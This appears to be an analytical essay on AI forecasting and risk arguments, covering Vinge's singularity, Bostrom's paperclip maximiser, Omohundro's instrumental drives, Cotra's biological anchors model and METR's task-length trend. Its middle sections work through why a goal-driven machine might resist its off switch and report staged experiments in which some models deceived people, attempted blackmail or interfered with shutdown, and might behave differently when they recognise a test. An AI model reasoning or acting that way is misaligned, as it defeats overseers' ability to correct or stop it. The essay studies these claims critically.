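1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades, and will go on doing so.
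2. Once hardware is substantially more powerful than the brain, people will be able to build a machine as intelligent as a person.
3. Shortly after that, they will be able to build a more intelligent one.
4. More intelligent machines will speed up progress, including the creation of machines more intelligent still.
5. Therefore, within about thirty years, change will become so fast that present ways of understanding the world no longer apply.

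Vinge thought that computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology might also produce superhuman intelligence, and he saw having several possible routes as another reason to be confident that it would happen.

Vinge repeated Good's argument for runaway progress and added a date, which he based largely on the trend in hardware. That trend was well measured, but he also assumed that intelligence would follow fairly soon once the hardware was good enough. He expected many false starts with the software, and nobody knew how much hardware was enough. Most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people supposed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

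Vinge made this forecast much easier to check than his 1983 one. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the forecast failed, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful machines that never "woke up". The thirty years ended in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far from superhuman at most things. But computing power has kept growing, so the sign of failure he named has not appeared, and his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

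In about 2014, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* dismissed the singularity as a faith based on science fiction. It quoted the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that AI was not heading towards general intelligence at all and that people were just building better specialised systems. His claim fairly described the chess and quiz programs of the time, but it was a poor forecast, since a single language model now writes software, translates and solves research problems.

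### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the paperclip maximiser in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). With the steps filled in from the rest of the paper and from later work, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.
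2. It could have almost any goal, including one as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible.
3. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to keep that goal, gather resources and stop anyone who got in its way.
4. It would probably be powerful enough to succeed.
5. Therefore, if somebody built a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

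Bostrom imagined that this might happen by accident, if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals.

He meant paperclips only as an example. According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example works because nobody is likely to build such a machine and paperclips have little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many other goals would illustrate the same point. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis converts all available matter into computer processors. Another AI, with the goal of increasing the number of smiles as a proxy for human happiness, reshapes people's faces.

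The machine in these examples is not hostile to people. The Singularity Institute, a research group that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, thought an AI might divert scarce resources that people need to survive. It considered this danger more plausible than a rebellion by resentful robots, which it dismissed as science fiction.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence. The main reason to believe it is that knowing how the world works doesn't settle what to aim for. For example, if a programmer reverses one sign in a chess engine, the engine will search for losing moves as thoroughly as it searched for winning ones.

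The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. If the word means only skill at achieving goals, a machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue nothing but paperclips. But Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms people in practically every field, which would include ethics. A machine that reasoned about ethics better than any person might conclude that it should stop making paperclips.

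Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but he holds that its motives would depend on its designers. People, too, can follow a moral argument and not act on it. This seems a good enough answer if the claim is only that strange goals are possible, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then train them to behave in ways people approve of, which ought to make some goals far more probable than others.

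Bostrom argues that the machine would keep its goal because an agent judges every option by the goal it has now, and by that standard a change of goal will usually look like a mistake. He limits this argument to minds with a definite top goal, and says that people may not have one. Language models may not have one either, since nobody writes a goal into them in the way Bostrom imagined.

### Resources and the off switch

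The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro did much to develop the claim that almost any goal gives a machine the same few reasons for action. He argued in 2008 that AI systems would develop certain "drives" even if nobody programmed them in. One of his examples is a superintelligent computer whose only purpose is to play good chess. It can't win any more games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more processors, which would let it look further ahead. It would want to become more intelligent only as a means to playing better chess, and Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

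A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such reasons can be. A paperclip machine would make 1,000 more clips if its owners switched it off tonight, and a million if it stopped them. It has only a 1% chance of stopping them, but if it fails, it still makes 1,000. Resisting therefore yields an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990 clips, about eleven times as many as giving in. This result depends on the goal being open-ended. If the machine only had to make 1,000 clips, or also had the goal of obeying its owners, it might have no reason to resist.

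Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AI systems could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They think the weak claim is almost certainly true. The strong claim depends on several assumptions that Omohundro didn't defend.

The most important assumption is that AI systems will turn themselves into maximisers of expected utility. An agent of this kind gives each possible outcome *o* a score *U(o)*, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

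EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The paperclip machine above does this, with one point per clip. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that an agent that decides in any other way is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

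Armstrong and colleagues doubt that this would put much pressure on a real machine. People break the theorem's rules but seldom lose money repeatedly in this way. No real agent has enough computing power to carry out the full calculation. A machine might also reasonably avoid combining everything it values into one formula, because it could permanently lose some of those values.

They also use people as a test case. If a machine could have any motive that a person can have, people should show Omohundro's drives too. Some do, but many reject powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Omohundro would have to show that machines will have different motives from these people, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find no real evidence in his paper for either.

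### A conditional claim without a date

Even if every step is right, the paperclip argument establishes only what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of system. Someone who wants the probability of a disaster of this kind has to multiply three numbers:

P(disaster) = P(S) × P(G | S) × P(D | S and G)

In the paperclip maximiser scenario, somebody builds a superintelligence, it has an open-ended goal with no place for human welfare, and it gets its way. Bostrom's argument is mostly a reason to think that a superintelligence with such a goal would probably get its way. The orthogonality thesis adds that there is some chance of a superintelligence having such a goal. Neither is evidence about whether or when anyone will build one.

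In 2003, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence might take much longer than a few decades. He claimed only that there was no good reason to assign a negligible probability to its arrival within the lifetime of some people then alive. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. The paperclip argument does not depend on that forecast.

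He made a bolder claim about speed, suggesting that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, because reaching human level seemed much the harder step. So far, AI has overtaken human experts in different years in different fields, and it still trails them in some. This doesn't look much like a single threshold followed by a leap, although the last stage could still be fast.

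### Nordmann's "if and then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that people who speculate about technology tend to treat a possibility as though it were already a fact. In *If and Then* (2007), which is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he describes how a writer starts with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. In one of his examples, if people could abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann objects when this question becomes a charge of complicity in murder against anyone who doubts the research today.

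Nordmann finds the same fault in a 2006 essay by Bostrom, which argues that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. According to Nordmann, Bostrom treats uncertainty as though it made the two outcomes equally likely, and leaves doubters to prove their case. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and didn't have to assume any scientific breakthrough. He also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people who devote it to remote futures neglect the technologies being developed around them.

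Nordmann reads a lot into a sentence in which Bostrom only asks people to consider a possibility. Human-level AI by 2050 also turned out to be an unlucky example of an incredible future, since the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave it even odds by 2042. But Nordmann's logical point still stands, because the progress of AI after 2007 made such dates credible, and the argument from first principles was no stronger in 2024 than in 2003.

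The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that an ethics without speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She thinks people should direct their attention wherever it will do the most good, whether or not the scenario is speculative. A sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely, which is why people insure their houses. But insurers have a rough idea of how often houses burn down. The paperclip argument provides no estimate of probability, and without one, almost any imaginable catastrophe would deserve attention on these grounds.

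Some philosophers allow speculation but restrict its use. Grunwald accepts it as a kind of exploratory philosophy, but never as applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School goes further, arguing that idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, never practical recommendations. This seems too strict. An engineer who learns that a bridge of a certain shape would collapse has a practical reason not to build one, even if nobody is planning a bridge. An AI designer can use the paperclip argument in the same way.

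The Serbian artist and scholar Dejan Grba rejects the tradition almost entirely. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he traces it from Good and Vinge to Bostrom and attributes its appeal to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. An argument can appeal to people for bad reasons and still be sound, so this criticism does little to refute it. Grba's stronger objection is that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted and never explains how it would come about. Good's argument has the same gap, because it starts with the ultraintelligent machine already built. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom and Omohundro don't say that it would. In their account, the machine seeks power only because power helps it to make paperclips or win at chess.

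### Stories and thought experiments

Good and Vinge both acknowledged the influence of fiction on their work. Good wrote that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, and Vinge cited a Greg Bear story in which the world changes within hours. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against using stories as evidence. A writer decides what happens in a story, so a person who brings up *The Terminator* in an argument about AI treats an invented event as an observed one.

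Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares apply the same rule to people who dismiss AI risk because it sounds like fiction. They do so in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though his burned for days. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to build such a bomb before Germany did. Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had ignored them because he had read about the idea in a novel.

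This is a good answer to anyone whose only objection is that AI risk sounds like science fiction. But Roosevelt's advisers also had experimental evidence. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms the previous December, and physicists had measured the energy released. Bostrom had no comparable evidence in 2003.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives thought experiments a more limited role. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) argues that larger AI systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed, so the natural assumption that future systems will resemble present ones will sometimes be badly wrong. Imagining a much more capable system can draw attention to behaviour that present systems are too weak to show.

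In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt also said roughly how much thought experiments should count, giving them a weight of 2, compared with 4 for current machine learning and 3 for complex systems in general. Six other comparisons, including evolution, the economy and human beings, got 0.5 or less each, so thought experiments have about 19% of the total weight. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he would change them for different questions, but it seems sensible to use the paperclip maximiser in this way, to correct forecasts based on other evidence rather than to replace that evidence.

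### Possibility and timing

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, separates showing that something is possible from predicting when it will come. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that rockets could reach space. His mathematics was sound, but nobody could have used it to predict that the first satellite would go up in 1957, because the date depended on wars, budgets and politics. Good and Bostrom may likewise be right about what a machine could do, even though Good predicted the wrong century for it.

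Nordmann would reply that people often confuse what the laws of nature permit with what anyone can build. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly criticises people who imagine future technologies without limits. Tsiolkovsky could calculate the exhaust speed a rocket needed, but Good could not say what an ultraintelligent machine required. Human brains prove that matter can be as intelligent as a person, but not that anything can far surpass people at everything. Chess programs and other narrow systems do show that machines can far surpass people in particular fields.

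### Getting a test out of an argument

Armstrong and colleagues think researchers can often draw a testable prediction from even a very philosophical argument, although the prediction is usually weaker than the original claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a particular mathematical sentence that refers to itself. Nobody knows how to test this claim, but it suggests that advanced AI systems will have trouble with self-reference, which researchers can check.

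Good (1962) thought it very important whether people would be able to program computers effectively in ordinary typed language. He expected this to become possible if and only if nearly perfect machine translation did. Programmers now describe what they want in plain English and a model writes the code, and the same models translate very well. Good was right to connect the two abilities, but this is not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion following.

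The claim about the off switch can be tested more directly. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but the reasoning should apply to any system that can plan and that learns it will be shut down before it finishes a task. So researchers can give a capable model an ordinary task, say nothing about self-preservation, and let it discover that its operators intend to replace it. If Omohundro is right, the model will sometimes try to prevent this. The researchers also need comparison trials in which the replacement will carry on with the same task. The model then has much less reason to resist, so if it resists just as often, Omohundro's explanation is probably wrong.

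In staged experiments, some models from 2025 and 2026 deceived people, attempted blackmail or interfered with a shutdown. The results varied a great deal with the model and the wording of its instructions.

These findings support the weak claim that AI systems could develop such drives, but it is uncertain how far the findings apply to ordinary use. A comment in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's Claude models to job applicants who often fail character tests but are hired anyway, on the grounds that the tests weren't real life. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it misunderstands the test's purpose. Language models have also learned from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that resists may be working out how to finish its task or imitating those stories, and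 researchers can't tell which just by counting how often models resist.

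## The biological anchors model of 2020

Vinge took his date from the trend in computer hardware, but he couldn't say how much hardware a machine as intelligent as a person would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the amount. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), is the best-known attempt to replace guesses about when advanced AI will arrive with a calculation.

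Cotra pictured transformative AI (TAI) raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and asked when someone could afford to train such a model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues record that other researchers had by then extrapolated separate trends in training compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra combined such trends in one forecasting model and compared the result with "anchors", which are quantities from biology such as the amount of computing a brain does in a lifetime.

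Her model gave a 10% chance that the computing needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that readers could roughly treat these as the chances that transformative AI will exist by those dates.

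### The calculation

Cotra's method has five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second the human brain performs. An operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication.
2. Estimate how many a transformative model would perform, allowing for engineers being less efficient than nature.
3. Choose an anchor, and use it to estimate how many operations it would take to train the model with the methods of 2020.
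4. Project how many operations the largest training run will be able to afford each year, using the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend.
5. Find the year in which the amount affordable overtakes the amount required.

Cotra used a spread of probability for the amount required, so her answer is also a spread of dates.

To estimate the brain's computing power, Cotra relied on a separate Open Philanthropy study, whose author consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many.

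Most of her anchors also need an estimate of how much the model must learn from. A neural network stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. Judging by existing networks, one that performed 10¹⁶ operations a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Networks with more parameters need more training examples, so Cotra wrote:

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

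F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from experiments on how the amount of data needed grows with model size, and α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This may be about a second for a model that predicts the next word, and a year for one that is learning to run a business.

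Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought values from one second to several years were plausible. With a typical horizon of 32 seconds, her median requirement was 10³¹ operations, which works out to about 3 × 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts a year, the requirement rises at least a millionfold.

### Six anchors

| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Median operations | Weight |
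|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
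| Evolution | All the computing in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The weights are her own judgement.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity, and the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

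This figure is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that played the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because machines learn much less efficiently than children. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics, which a machine would have to learn. She then reasoned that if a training run not much larger than AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have done it. She therefore ruled out most of the possibilities that required so little computation, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

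For the evolution anchor, Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, because animals with tiny nervous systems have always been so numerous. She assumed that 10²¹ of these creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

This estimate counts only what happened inside the animals and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts instead from the physics of computation and reaches 1.8 × 10⁴⁰, about a sixth of Cotra's figure, which is a small difference on this scale.

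Cotra was sceptical of the genome anchor. Mice and people have genomes of about the same size, so if genome size determined how much computation learning takes, a few million dollars would have been enough to train a machine to pick up new video games as well as a person. Nobody had managed this, despite various attempts.

### What seventeen orders of magnitude do to the date

The plain lifetime count and the evolution count differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, so at the same price per operation, the lifetime count's 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $10 million in 2020, which many companies could afford. The evolution anchor would have cost 10²⁴ dollars, roughly ten billion times what the world produces in a year.

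Growth turns this absurd ratio into a manageable number of years. For the period after 2025, Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the operations needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Taking three years for the algorithms, the amount of training that money can buy grows each year by a factor of

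2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3) ≈ 2.2

A tenfold increase then takes about three years, so seventeen take about fifty. The plain lifetime count therefore implies transformative AI by 2020, and the evolution count implies it in about 2070. The latter date would be later still because Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output.

Most of her probability lies between these extremes, so the strange anchors at either end matter less than they seem. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The rate of growth matters far more, because it applies to every order of magnitude that has to be crossed.

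### Measurements, estimates and the linking assumption

Cotra had measurements of past chip prices, past spending on training, and algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had measured algorithmic progress by retraining leading image-recognition programs released from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than the oldest to reach the same score, so the requirement halved every 16 months.

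The brain's operations per second, the horizon length and all future spending were estimates. Some of them were uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that a network that does about as much computing as a brain would be able to do transformative work if it got enough training by methods like those of 2020. She gave about an 80% chance that the training compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor.

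One of her arguments was that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animal brains did in one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She also noted that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she didn't find obviously wrong. But nobody has a scale for comparing bees with language models, so this check is very rough.

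People disagreed about how useful a model with so many uncertain inputs could be. A reviewer who commented on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra announced her work, compared the model to a climate model and thought everyone should use some version of it. People who thought data was a worse bottleneck than computing, for example, could change the inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist was less impressed. He argued that the model added little to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since steady exponential growth will eventually pass any threshold. These views are compatible, because the model helps people find out what their assumptions imply but provides little evidence for those assumptions.

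### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written largely as imaginary conversations with forecasters. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried it in 1988, using the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky expects that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish a new biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

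His main objection was that the anchors have no causal connection with how people build AI. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Evolution searched for intelligence differently from how researchers do, so without a theory of how the two searches compare, the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to how much researchers will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that needed much less computation, so he thought dates around 2050 were too late.

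Karnofsky replied later that month that most of this criticism addressed assumptions Cotra hadn't made about how people would develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021), he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful for setting rough limits. He argued that if companies will be able to afford enormous training runs by a certain date, transformative AI will probably arrive by about that date, and a cleverer way to build it could only make it arrive sooner.

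This is a more modest claim than a median of 2052, and easier to defend. It still needs the linking assumption, because the date is not an upper bound if enormous training runs don't produce the ability. Yudkowsky had also anticipated this reply. In one of his imaginary conversations, the forecaster retreats to calling the estimate a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky answers that anyone who expects a shortcut should then give an earlier date as a best guess.

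The comparison with watts is less convincing. Using more electrical power doesn't make a computer more intelligent, but for more than a decade, training AI systems with more compute has reliably made them more capable. So it is reasonable to forecast AI from computing power. But this evidence comes from experiments on AI systems, and doesn't show that the brain's operation count is the right threshold for artificial general intelligence.

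### From 2050 to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Part of the change came from hardware. She had based her price of computing on an older Nvidia chip, and the next one was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, although large companies pay a third to a half as much. She had also assumed a training run would get a third of a chip's theoretical speed, and companies were now getting about half. Together these corrections meant a dollar in 2025 would buy nearly ten times as many operations as she had thought.

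At the growth rate worked out above, a factor of ten accounts for only about three years of the shift. The rest came mostly from changes in her judgement. She had come to think that training on short examples might be enough, and that AI able to automate scientific research, including AI research, would already be transformative. She also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was less likely than she had before, which on its own would have pushed her date later.

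In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about some of the same inputs in a tournament. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares their answers with Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
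| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Operations needed halve every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% using her own, and the median moves to about 2090. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, they put the chance by 2070 at under 4%, whereas the model gives about 35% with their inputs.

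The superforecasters' predictions for hardware and spending soon proved wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that at least one training run had cost more than $35 million by 2023, though the largest still cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had predicted. Computing was also cheaper than either they or Cotra had expected, although her prediction was closer. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithms, but their question covered only image recognition.

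### How the inputs fared by 2026

Researchers often combine computing power and algorithmic progress in one number, called effective compute. If a company uses twice as many operations and each does the work of three, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Alexander's retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Crox mainly assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

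Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The computing power used in the largest training runs alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but they did not account for companies lengthening their training runs.

The models' main error was in algorithmic progress. They had efficiency improving by about 30% a year, when it was tripling. This accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She started with the 16-month halving time for image recognition and lengthened it, because she thought a narrow task with a clear score would be easier to improve on than a broad one. According to Alexander, later research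 found the opposite. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on simple tasks, while the hardest tasks still had a lot of room for improvement.

Cotra's error came from assuming that progress on image recognition, which Hernandez and Brown had measured, was a good guide, or even an optimistic one, to progress on the most advanced models. The error was not in the measurements themselves. A reader could easily mistake this input for a measurement because it was based on one.

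Some people noticed the problem early. Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran the model in 2022 with faster inputs. He complained that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for the speed of progress instead of a range. An update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) put his median for AGI at 2030 or earlier. Cotra's model had given dates that early less than a 10% chance.

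Researchers still dispute how fast algorithms improve. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing needed to match an earlier model may fall 60-fold each year, twenty times the rate in Epoch AI's data. A commenter replied that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected a result similar to earlier estimates.

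Cotra projected the inputs separately, but they also affect each other. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that when better algorithms make AI cheaper, companies will probably shift money to it from other things. If so, a forecaster who underestimates algorithmic progress is likely to underestimate spending too.

### Has anyone tested the linking assumption?

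When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median for AGI came out at 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the basic method was sound, since many people in the field now expect AGI around then. But this only compares one forecast with others, and forecasters in 2026 have all seen the same growth in computing and the same new models. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the model is right about how much computing AGI requires. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups test them as rigorously as climate models are tested.

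The growth of compute since 2020 allows a rough check of the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ operations using 2020 methods. They would have passed Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor in about 2025. Economic growth is still far below 30% a year, which is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. The evidence is limited because businesses take time to adopt new technology and the anchor's probability distribution extends well above its median.

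Cotra's discussion of short horizons has held up better. In July 2020 she expected that models trained on short examples could do much of the work of programmers, research assistants and customer service staff. Alexander says that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and isn't yet AGI. He seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience a model needs in training to learn from its mistakes. After training, a model may be able to do much longer tasks. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word, and the best of them now complete software projects that take people hours or days. So skills learned on short examples seem to transfer to longer work, although companies now also train models on longer tasks.

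At the recent rate of growth, effective compute will reach the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in the early 2030s. That rate may not last, because spending can't triple every year for long. If training runs pass both medians and AI still can't do transformative work, the linking assumption will be wrong, and better data on chips and algorithms won't fix it.

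## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Cotra had to assume how much computing a model would need before it could do transformative work. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported that the length of software task the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

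Forecasters had lacked a series this long because most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and nobody can compare scores on a new test with scores on the one it replaced. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write complex programs in one go. No test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks and placed them on a common scale, the time humans take to complete them.

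### How to measure a time horizon

The method has six steps:

1. Collect tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.
2. Time skilled people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives very slow attempts less weight. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length.
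3. Run AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a command line.
4. For each agent, fit an S-shaped "logistic" curve of its success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.
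6. Plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale by the models' release dates, and fit a straight line.

One of the easiest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

The curve in step 4 is

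p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is one hour and β is 0.86, an agent would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

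GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues also read failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for an hour. Its success rate on one-hour tasks is about 50% overall but varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

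### From one hour to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because a new employee takes about that long to become useful, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does.

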